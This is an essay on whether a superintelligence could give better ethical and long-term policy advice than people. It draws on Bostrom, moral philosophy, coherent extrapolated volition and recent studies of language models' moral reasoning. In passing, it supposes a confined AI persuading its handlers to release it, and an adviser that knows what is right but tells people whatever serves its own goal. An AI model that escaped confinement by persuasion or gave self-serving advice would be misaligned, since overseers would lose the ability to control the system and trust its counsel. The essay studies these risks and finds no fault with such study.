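# Superintelligent advice on ethics and long-term policy: its promise, its risks and the case for delay

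## What would it mean to take advice from a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, people could ask it the scientific and technical questions they now ask experts. They could also ask it what is right, what their society should aim for, and which policies would benefit people in the distant future. An AI system is an adviser if it answers such questions and recommends a course of action, but people still make the decisions. How far anyone should rely on such an adviser depends on the kind of question, how people use the answer and, above all, the system's goals.

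### Bostrom's argument of 2003

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page paper that he called a "cartoonish sketch". He starts from the definition above, which is almost the same as the one he used in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The fields he has in mind include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is smart in only one domain. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. That last point matters somewhat for advice, because a government could keep questioning a single intellect, but when it consults a large body of scientists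 it usually gets a report that many people negotiated and has trouble finding out why the report came out as it did.

Bostrom argues from this definition that a superintelligence would surpass people at ethics, to whatever extent ethics is a matter of thinking well. If a moral question has a correct answer that people could find by reasoning and weighing evidence, he expects a superintelligence to get it right more often than they do. He extends the claim to policy and long-term planning without any such condition. A superintelligence, he argues, would outperform people at working out which policies lead to which results and which means best serve a given aim.

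By definition, a superintelligence beats the best human minds at practically everything, including general wisdom. It would presumably beat them at ethics too, if ethics is a field in which an intellect can do better or worse, which it might not be. Engineers might also build a system that surpasses everyone in mathematics, medicine and strategy but is no wiser than its makers about right and wrong. Such a system could still count as a superintelligence, because the definition only requires it to be better at "practically" everything. Even if a superintelligence gives better advice than any person could, that advice may still be poor on some questions, such as those about the year 2126.

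Bostrom then suggests that people who had a superintelligence, or were about to get one, could leave many questions to it. Someone unsure how to evaluate a set of possible outcomes could ask the system to estimate how people would evaluate them after long and careful thought, with better memory and more intelligence. This is idealised reflection, meaning what a person would judge after thinking longer, with more knowledge and fewer errors. Someone who wants to set the system a goal wouldn't have to specify it in full detail, because the system could help work out what they meant. That would lower the risk that clumsy wording leads to a result they regret.

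He insists that the builders still face the hardest part, which is choosing the superintelligence's top-level goal. This choice matters enormously because the system might be able to bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it. Confining it may not help, since even a system on an isolated computer that can communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. An adviser is in much the same position, because it also uses words to change what people believe and do.

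People also cannot count on the usual signs to spot a bad adviser. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind may avoid some common human errors and biases but make mistakes that even the most hapless human would not.

Bostrom's remedy is to give the system philanthropic values from the start, with "friendliness" as its top goal. He argues that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly because it would judge every option, including rewriting its own goals, by whether it served that top goal. Adopting a different top goal would make friendly outcomes less likely, so the system would have no reason to do it. The argument requires a system with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal. Bostrom grants that people may not have these, and he recommends that builders adopt this design so that the argument applies. Today's leading models are instead large neural networks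 trained on text and feedback, and nobody can inspect one and identify a top goal. His argument therefore does not carry over to these systems, at least not in the form he gave it.

He lists several things that could go wrong, including a superintelligence that serves only its creators, one that pursues a mistaken goal such as making paperclips, and one that brings about a "false utopia", a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The false utopia is the failure most like bad advice, because people could choose it willingly. The paper concludes that the overall risk is lowest if superintelligence comes as soon as great care allows.

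### Alignment and moral realism

Where Bostrom wrote of friendliness, researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the degree to which an AI system in fact pursues the aims its makers or users intend. An aligned system is not necessarily friendly, since it could be perfectly aligned with an owner whose aims are bad. Alignment matters for advice because a system may know the right answer and not give it. More intelligence helps a system find the answer but does not, by itself, make it share what it finds. Bostrom suggested dealing with a clumsily worded request by asking the system what the request really meant, but this is useful only if the system already aims to find out and to report it faithfully. It also matters whose aims the system pursues, since a company might build an adviser that serves the company's interests better than those of the government consulting it.

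Bostrom's condition about "correct answers" belongs to an older debate. *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) explains that moral realists think people who call cruelty wrong or justice a virtue are trying to report moral facts, and that such facts exist. On this view, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise is true or false in the same way as the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Some accounts add that moral facts do not depend on human thought and practice. In what follows, "moral realism" means this stronger view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and "anti-realism" means the denial of that view.

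If moral realism is right, there are moral facts for an adviser to discover, but there might be some that no amount of reasoning could uncover. Bostrom's condition requires both that the facts exist and that there is a way to discover them.

Anti-realists disagree among themselves, and the consequences for advice differ a good deal:

- Noncognitivists think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude and reports nothing. An adviser could then still point out that someone's attitudes conflict, or that they rest on a factual mistake, but there would be no moral fact for it to pass on.
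- Error theorists think that moral claims do try to report facts and systematically fail. In that case the accurate reply to "would this be wrong?" is always no, which is of little use to a person trying to decide.
- Others, whom Joyce (2007) discusses in *Moral anti-realism* under the label of non-objectivism, accept moral facts but take them to depend on minds. An adviser would have to study people in order to learn what is right.

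Bostrom's example of idealised reflection concerns what a particular person would conclude after very long thought. That question can have an answer even if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. So the case for a superintelligent adviser does not depend on moral realism, although its answers would mean something different if moral realism were false.

### What people can ask

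A government deciding how much to spend now on reducing a danger a century away could ask an adviser three kinds of question. The first is about prediction, such as how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The second is about means, such as which programme would reduce the danger most for a given sum. The third is about ends, such as how much the interests of people living in a hundred years should count against those of taxpayers today. Bostrom's unconditional claim covers the first two kinds, and his conditional claim about ethics covers the third.

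In practice the questions are hard to keep apart, as a small calculation makes plain. (The figures are only for illustration.) Suppose the adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if the country does nothing, and the damage at $5 trillion. It also identifies the most effective programme, which costs $10 billion now and halves the chance. The programme then removes a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion, an expected benefit of $50 billion, or five times the cost. But the benefit arrives in a century, and governments usually give less weight to a benefit the later it comes. With a yearly discount rate *r*, a benefit 100 years away counts today for 1/(1 + *r*)^100 of its size:

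| Discount rate | Value today of $50 billion in 100 years | Worth $10 billion now? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | Yes |
| 1% | about $18.5 billion | Yes |
| 3% | about $2.6 billion | No |

Two governments could accept all of the adviser's predictions about the catastrophe and the programme and still reach opposite decisions because they use different discount rates. Their disagreement over the rate is partly about prediction, since people a century from now may be much richer, and a given sum would then matter less to them. It is also partly about whether someone's welfare should count for less merely because it comes later. An adviser that recommends spending the $10 billion takes a position on that ethical question, even if nobody asked it to.

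Questions about idealised reflection are hard to classify. If a government asks what its citizens would conclude about future generations after thinking about it for a very long time, the answer is a prediction, but the government would use it to decide what to ultimately aim for.

### How far people can rely on the answer

Reliance also comes in degrees. At the lightest, people take information from the adviser and do the rest themselves. With a recommendation, the adviser proposes a course and gives reasons, and people weigh the reasons. Deference is believing something because an adviser says it, without seeing for oneself why it is true; moral deference is deference about right and wrong. A handoff goes furthest: people let AI systems make high-stakes decisions themselves. For the country and its distant danger, the combinations look like this:

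| | Information | Recommendation | Deference | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Officials compare the adviser's estimate and evidence with their own | The adviser argues for planning on a 2% chance, and officials judge the argument | Officials believe the 2% although none of them can follow the calculation | The system sets the official estimate, and spending rises or falls with it automatically |
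| **Means** | Ministers get a list of programmes with costs and likely effects | The adviser ranks the programmes and explains the ranking | Ministers believe the top programme is best without seeing why | The system signs the contracts and moves money between programmes |
| **Ends** | Parliament reads the arguments for and against discounting later people's welfare | The adviser argues for equal weight, and parliament debates the case | Parliament accepts equal weight because the adviser concluded it | The system chooses the weight, and the budget follows |

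Recommendation and deference may involve exactly the same text, and differ only in how the reader uses it. A minister who works through the reasons and finds them convincing is not deferring, but one who skips to the conclusion and accepts it is. The line between deference and handoff is also blurred, because a cabinet that approves every recommendation unread has in effect stopped deciding, even though it formally still does.

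Bostrom's 2003 paper combines some of these degrees when it refers to delegating both "investigations and decisions". He later proposed a narrower principle. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, an encyclopedia-style entry that cites his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as the view that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than people's, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. This principle is about what to believe, so handing over decisions requires a further argument. The principle also has a gap, because it concerns what the superintelligence believes, while people have access only to what it tells them. Without alignment, the two may differ.

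A country need not rely on the advice to the same degree for every question. It could defer on the probability of the catastrophe, as people already defer to weather forecasters, ask for a recommendation on the programme, and ask only for information about ends. But these questions can be hard to separate. The discount rate looks like a technical number, so officials who defer on it may be deferring on ends without noticing.

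### How close such systems are in December 2026

No existing system meets Bostrom's definition, but in 1998 Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, and some current forecasts fall well inside that window. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check each step. Both fields have agreed standards of success, which questions about ends mostly lack. AI is also speeding up its own development. AP (2026), citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic is improving its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence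 that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Largely because of that assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. If nobody deliberately slows development, they see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was far more cautious about a lower bar, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree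 such AI exists before 2100. If so, the median expert's date for it was 2050, and the median superforecaster's (a forecaster with a strong record) was 2047. However, the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment, and its forecast on a nearer question already looked too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

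## Could a machine be better than people at ethics?

AI may soon outperform experts at nearly every task that has an agreed standard of success. It doesn't follow that it will outperform anyone at ethics. Bostrom compressed the argument that it would into two sentences. Written out, it runs:

1. Some moral questions have correct answers that a thinker can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence.
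2. A more intelligent thinker reasons better and weighs evidence better, about moral questions as about others.
3. So a superintelligence would answer those moral questions correctly more often than people do.

The conclusion covers only "those" questions, and there may be few of them. Moral reasoning usually starts from judgements such as "pointless suffering is bad", and the argument takes for granted that a superintelligence's starting judgements would be at least as good as people's. If they were worse, better reasoning could lead it further from the truth.

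### Are there answers to reach?

Moral realism, even if true, doesn't explain how any mind comes to know the moral facts. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, and expects AI to get closer than people even if it falls short. The main argument is an analogy with humans. People seem to know some things that nobody can check, such as that stars which have receded beyond the visible universe still exist. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than this sort of knowledge, and philosophical ability came along with general intelligence. AI developers could aim at philosophical ability directly, so they should be able to do better than evolution did.

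The analogy works best for beliefs that almost everybody shares. A government would want superintelligent advice on questions that still divide thoughtful people, and it is unclear that humans have any knowledge of the answers for a machine to improve on. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that claims about artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists. The evolutionary story also gives reason for doubt as well as confidence. If people have certain moral intuitions because those intuitions helped their ancestors to reproduce, some of them are probably wrong, and a model that learns from human writing will pick those up too.

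If anti-realism is true, whether the argument works depends on which kind. It fails if error theorists or noncognitivists are right. A noncognitivist could still expect a superintelligence to be much better than people at spotting conflicting attitudes and factual mistakes, which is a good part of what people want from moral advice. If moral facts exist but depend on human attitudes, the argument holds, though extrapolating what people value is itself a hard problem.

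Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes an awkward consequence of this last possibility in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. To answer, people have to extend their existing moral practices. There may be several reasonable ways to do this, and people may care a lot which one they end up with even though none is objectively correct. In that case there is no reason to expect every sufficiently intelligent mind to reach the human answer, as one might expect in mathematics. Teaching a machine ethics would be more like raising it in a particular culture. Different people might also extend their practices in different ways, so "better at ethics" would have to mean better by somebody's standards.

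### Does moral insight need feeling?

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that many philosophers have argued that computers can't make moral judgements because doing so requires experience of joy and suffering. How much this threatens the argument that a machine could be better than people at ethics depends on what these experiences are supposed to contribute.

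Feeling might be a source of evidence about ethics, in which case someone who has never been in pain can't see for themselves what is bad about it. A machine without feelings could still get that evidence from people's testimony, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows from her patients that it is dreadful. Bentham's Bulldog notes that current models, having learned from human writing, already describe pointless intense pain as bad. But there is no testimony about experiences nobody has had, such as what life would be like for a digital mind, and there a machine without feelings could make mistakes that nobody could notice. Bentham's Bulldog's fallback is to have conscious AI do the reflecting, but somebody would first have to know how to make a conscious machine and whether it was all right to make one for this purpose.

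Moral competence might instead include feeling. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That may well be right, but an adviser without any concern for others might still give correct answers, just as a colour-blind person with a spectrometer can sort paints correctly.

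### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A superintelligence that knew what is right might still not care about it. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom and Steve Omohundro developed, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people usually want for what it buys.

The opposing view is that intelligence brings moral insight and that moral insight improves an agent's goals. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, presents the case for this view before arguing against it. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany (Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception), while large parts of the German population did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the most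 famous physicists who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler.

Müller and Cannon have a better objection, which Dung also discusses. They argue that people can step back from their goals and ask whether they are morally defensible, and that a superintelligence could do the same, so it should converge on reasonable goals. Dung accepts that a superintelligence would have this ability but denies that it would have a reason to use it. If its only final goal has nothing to do with morality, giving up that goal would usually make the goal less likely to be achieved. Similarly, a footballer who wants their team to win has a reason to keep wanting that, since they might otherwise join the other side.

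Bostrom used this reasoning to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it applies equally to bad goals. It also has the same limitation, that nobody can find a definite final goal in today's models. Dung gives some tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for a superintelligence built with something like current machine learning, especially reinforcement learning (training by reward), but he says most of his argument is defensive.

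Realists can also appeal to moral internalism, the view that a moral judgement necessarily motivates whoever makes it. On this view, if there are moral facts and a superintelligence comes to know them, it will be moved by them. Dung rejects this objection too, and there are at least two ways to resist it. The motivation might be real but too weak to override G. Or the system might accurately represent what is wrong, and use this to predict what people will do, without ever making a moral judgement in the internalists' sense.

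The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. They argue that humans treat each other and other animals so badly that a powerful machine with merely human standards would amplify human failings, such as the readiness to ignore the suffering of strangers. They expect superhuman machines to be better than people at finding the moral high ground, but think somebody must first tell the machines clearly enough what to look for. That is difficult because people are confused and divided about it themselves. Price and Vold's optimism is about ability, so an orthogonality theorist could agree with them, even though they may seem to be on the other side.

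Carlsmith also separates capability from disposition. He thinks advanced AI will probably become capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and that the main challenge is to make it disposed to do so. An AI adviser would need less of this disposition than an AI ruler. It could report accurately what justice requires without caring about justice, as long as it cared about reporting accurately. If it cared about neither, it would tell people whatever served its goal.

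### The missing answer key

Developers would have to train this disposition into a system, and they have little to train it on in ethics. In mathematics, they can reward a model for proofs that a computer can check. In forecasting, they can wait for the outcome or ask about past events. Carlsmith argues that ethics never supplies empirical feedback of this kind. Researchers can observe people reaching agreement on a moral question, but that doesn't show that the view they agree on is right.

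One early system, MedEthEx, treated a medical ethicist's verdicts as the correct answers. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, she scored how strongly four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) applied to each possible response, then said which response was right. The program inferred a rule that explained all her verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needed one definite verdict for each case and so couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it approximated what one particular ethicist would have advised.

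The developers of today's language models collect ratings from many people, which avoids that difficulty but creates another. A model trained on ratings learns to produce whatever raters like. If they can't tell a wise answer from one that merely sounds wise, training rewards both equally, and sounding wise is probably easier to learn. More intelligence may not help, because a more capable model would also be better at predicting what its raters want to hear.

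### What people's ratings measure

Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence about what people like in moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing which came from GPT-4 and which from undergraduates. The raters preferred GPT-4's. A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, also compared a model with an expert. First, 501 US adults compared moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo with explanations by other participants, and rated the model's slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's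 advice above Appiah's on every measure, including moral correctness, except nuance, where the difference was not significant.

Style probably explains some of this. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni's team, attributes the raters' preference to style. Meincke and colleagues tried to remove the effect by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, so that it couldn't have seen Appiah's answers. On a seven-point scale, raters then found the AI's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When other participants had to choose, they picked the AI's advice 57% of the time. The 11 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics who made this choice picked it 55.5% of the time, but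 with so few experts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly a third to three quarters.

People also judge advice partly by who they think wrote it. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% preferred a human adviser when asked before they saw any advice. Among those who saw both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were hidden. *A moral Turing test*, which used the older GPT-3.5, likewise found that people agreed more with a justification if they believed a human had written it, whether or not one had.

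People rate the moral advice of models that developers have since replaced about as highly as a respected ethicist's, and sometimes higher. These ratings are good evidence of how readily people might follow such advice, but weak evidence of whether it is correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this point in *Scientific American*'s "AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist", saying that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. Having nine hundred raters doesn't solve this problem, because none of them can check the advice against a known correct answer. And since training on ratings rewards approval, we would expect high approval whether or not the models' judgement was good.

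Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 Nature paper about testing AI morality, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. May doubts that current tests can tell the two apart (UAB Reporter, 2026). Models have read the standard test questions and commentary on them, and in one case models gave opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a brief open-ended reply instead of offering multiple choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. This problem would matter most in new cases, where people would most want a superintelligence's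 help.

### Feedback without an answer key

Philosophers have never had an answer key either, but they still reject some theories. They test a principle against particular cases, compare those cases with others that seem alike, and revise whichever judgement they are less sure of. They hope to reach reflective equilibrium, where principles and judgements fit together. For example, someone might think that animals' pain doesn't matter because animals can't reason. A critic could reply that newborn babies can't reason either. The person then has to drop the principle, find another difference between animals and babies, or accept that babies' pain doesn't matter. Very few people will accept that, which counts against the principle. Such comparisons provide feedback on ethical theories, and a superintelligence could run them over millions of cases.

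But someone who does accept the conclusion about babies is consistent. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent without correcting errors in their starting points, and offers two plans for addressing this. The first relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever they concluded. The resulting systems would grade the next generation, and so on. In the second plan, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences with different rules for forming beliefs, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and put the moral questions to the systems that use those rules.

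The ladder of graders works only if every generation can recognise reasoning better than its own. If the first graders reward something slightly wrong, later generations may inherit the mistake. Shulman's plan also depends on methods that work in physics and forecasting working in ethics, where a lot may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog would also look for convergence, since separately trained systems that reach the same moral conclusion might agree because it is true. But they might also agree because they were trained on the same texts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agree with each other about the moral grounds for a verdict considerably more than they agree with people. On questions of duty, the overlap between the principles models picked and those people picked was only 0.235, where 1 would be a perfect match.

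Researchers can at least measure consistency without knowing the right answers, and two teams did so in 2026 with apparently opposite results. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 cases with the help of AI and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added material that should make no moral difference, such as an unrelated emotional story or an old chat history, and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This result was more optimistic than the one Kilov and several of the same co-authors had reached a year earlier.

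Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested something more demanding. They showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than disobedience, and disobedience worse than unfairness, it should also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. If it doesn't, no ranking of wrongs could have produced its choices. The team used violations at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices:

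- In 60% of the sets, the options that the model favoured fitted a single ranking.
- Only 13% passed when the team also required the model to favour each of those options with a probability of at least 90%.
- In 26 of 30 comparisons, merely swapping which violation came first changed the ranking or the places where it broke down.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral hierarchy much like that of most people. But in the models they checked, the averaged hierarchy matched none of the individual sets of answers. Studies that report only averages could therefore make models look more principled than they are. People are also sensitive to the order of options. The models were tested with their reasoning switched off, so the result probably understates what they could do with it switched on.

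The two findings are compatible, because Kilov and colleagues measured whether models notice the same considerations each time, while Wasson and colleagues measured whether they weigh them the same way. A model could notice considerations reliably but weigh them erratically. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, because officials can often list the considerations themselves but need help weighing them when they conflict.

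### Do smarter models reason better about ethics?

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats weighing considerations as one of five parts of moral competence, along with identifying what is relevant, attaching moral reasons to it, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu, Michael Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write criteria for grading models' reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. These range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising cooking to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and a language model judged whether the text that other models produced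 while thinking met them.

The models avoided harmful recommendations about four times in five. They met fewer than half the criteria for logical process, which includes making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting considerations. Some of the low scores may be due more to the criteria than to the models. The team had experts write analyses of 30 cases, each about 500 words long. These were meant to be high quality but averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

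Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the MoReBench benchmark made models look worse than they are. They asked three leading models to write marking criteria, as the human experts had, and found that the models' criteria captured 83.6–89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Rewriting those raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

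However, listing considerations is easier than weighing them, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning. They also had one AI model rewrite the criteria and another review the changes, and broader criteria are naturally easier to meet. The study with the cluttered cases, which Lazar co-wrote, compares using AI to judge AI's moral sensitivity to "having the students mark each other's homework", and the same worry applies here. Still, the re-analysis shows that the original scores depended heavily on how the experts had worded their criteria.

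So far, these tests also don't support the premise that greater intelligence brings better moral reasoning. *MoReBench* scores had almost no correlation with scores for mathematics, coding, general reasoning or popularity with users (the coefficients ran from −0.245 to 0.216). In several model families a smaller model beat the largest, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps, and correcting for length partly reversed this pattern. In Zhu and Lazar's re-analysis, models small enough to run on a laptop wrote criteria that captured 81.2–86.2% of the experts' content, about as much as the leading models did. Intelligence may make little difference to moral reasoning, but these tests may equally be measuring mostly knowledge of familiar considerations, which even small models have. The evidence against the premise is weak because none of the models was close to superintelligence.

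More reasoning can change a model's answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model that OpenAI built to reason before it answers, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time. A utilitarian would call this change progress and a Kantian would be alarmed by it, but the figures can't settle which of them is right.

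## Can a machine work out what people would value on reflection?

Developers who can't tell which moral views are right could give an AI a method for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. A simple version is the idealised reflection he described in 2003, in which the system estimates what people would conclude if they had far more time, better memories, more intelligence "and so forth". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what else "and so forth" should include.

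Giving a machine a list of values is risky because whoever writes the list will probably get something wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, every later generation might have had to live with slavery. Telling it to do what is "right" wouldn't have helped, because they would still have had to give it a question it could compute an answer to. "What would we think if we had learned and reflected more?" is closer to such a question.

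### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a superintelligence should aim at what people would value on reflection. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A system that extrapolates volition builds a detailed model of a person and predicts what that person would want under better conditions.

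The process would start from the volitions of all humans alive at the time. The programmers get no extra weight, partly because they have no special moral authority and partly because any other rule would give people a reason to fight over the project. Yudkowsky imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who honestly fear making a mistake. He would want them to include everybody, and they would want the same from him, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Animals get no vote at the start, though extrapolated humanity could later decide to give chimpanzees one.

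The system then asks what these people would want if they:

- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to cover thinking better, so that someone who would see a simpler plan after another week counts as wanting the simpler plan;
- were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include the killing;
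- had grown up farther together, so that the system models people influencing one another and not each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

The method also applies to itself. It counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and it can be rewritten or replaced according to their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point for finding out what system humanity wants.

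Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways such a prediction can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, where the person might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance volition once they heard the reasons, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

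The system combines people's volitions by looking for coherence, meaning strong agreement that no strong disagreement counters. This differs from a majority vote because strength and clarity count. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the system shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules before he finished the paper. He noted that if changing the method takes very wide agreement, humanity may get stuck with whatever the programmers wrote first.

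Where people don't converge, the system leaves the options open for them to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down, so failure should be visible and harmless.

Yudkowsky designed this for a system that acts, and he didn't want people to use it as an adviser. He guessed that a system that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. If everybody settles moral questions by asking their extrapolated selves, a faithful extrapolation of them would also just ask. This is a good reason not to ask about everything, but a weaker reason not to ask about one hard question, such as how much weight a government should give to people living a century from now, if citizens go on thinking about the rest.

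A more familiar worry is that the majority might be nasty even on reflection. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if only 20% of people care about fairness, the other 80% might accept a rule that lets anyone create conscious beings on their own computer and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the method, because programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on everyone. If he wrote down ten rights, he would also expect to get at least three wrong. He suggests instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

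But a veto can block moral progress as well as disasters. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. With an adviser, every government that hears the answer can reject it, as the judge can. This makes a bad answer less dangerous, but it also makes it easier to reject a good answer because it is shocking.

### Asking what is right instead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers two alternatives. A system built on moral rightness would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right, then do it. A system built on moral permissibility would do whatever humanity's coherent extrapolated volition prefers among the morally permissible actions. An adviser could answer the corresponding questions without acting on the answers.

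Building a system to do what is morally right avoids some awkward choices, such as whose volitions to include. This approach requires moral realism to be true, but *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015) notes that people could tell the system to check this and do something else if it is false. If realism is true, such a system is morally better than one that does what people want, but it might be terrible for people.

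*Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes Bostrom's illustration. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an action is right only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The system might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so everybody would probably die. Switching to moral permissibility wouldn't save them, because on this theory the best action is also the only permissible one. It would help only if the true morality leaves people some latitude, as most people assume.

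| Instruction | If there are no moral facts | If hedonistic utilitarianism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Do what people would want on reflection | Works as before | People survive if they would want to on reflection |
| Do what is right | Needs a fallback | Hedonium everywhere |
| Do what people would want, within what is permissible | Needs a fallback | Hedonium everywhere |

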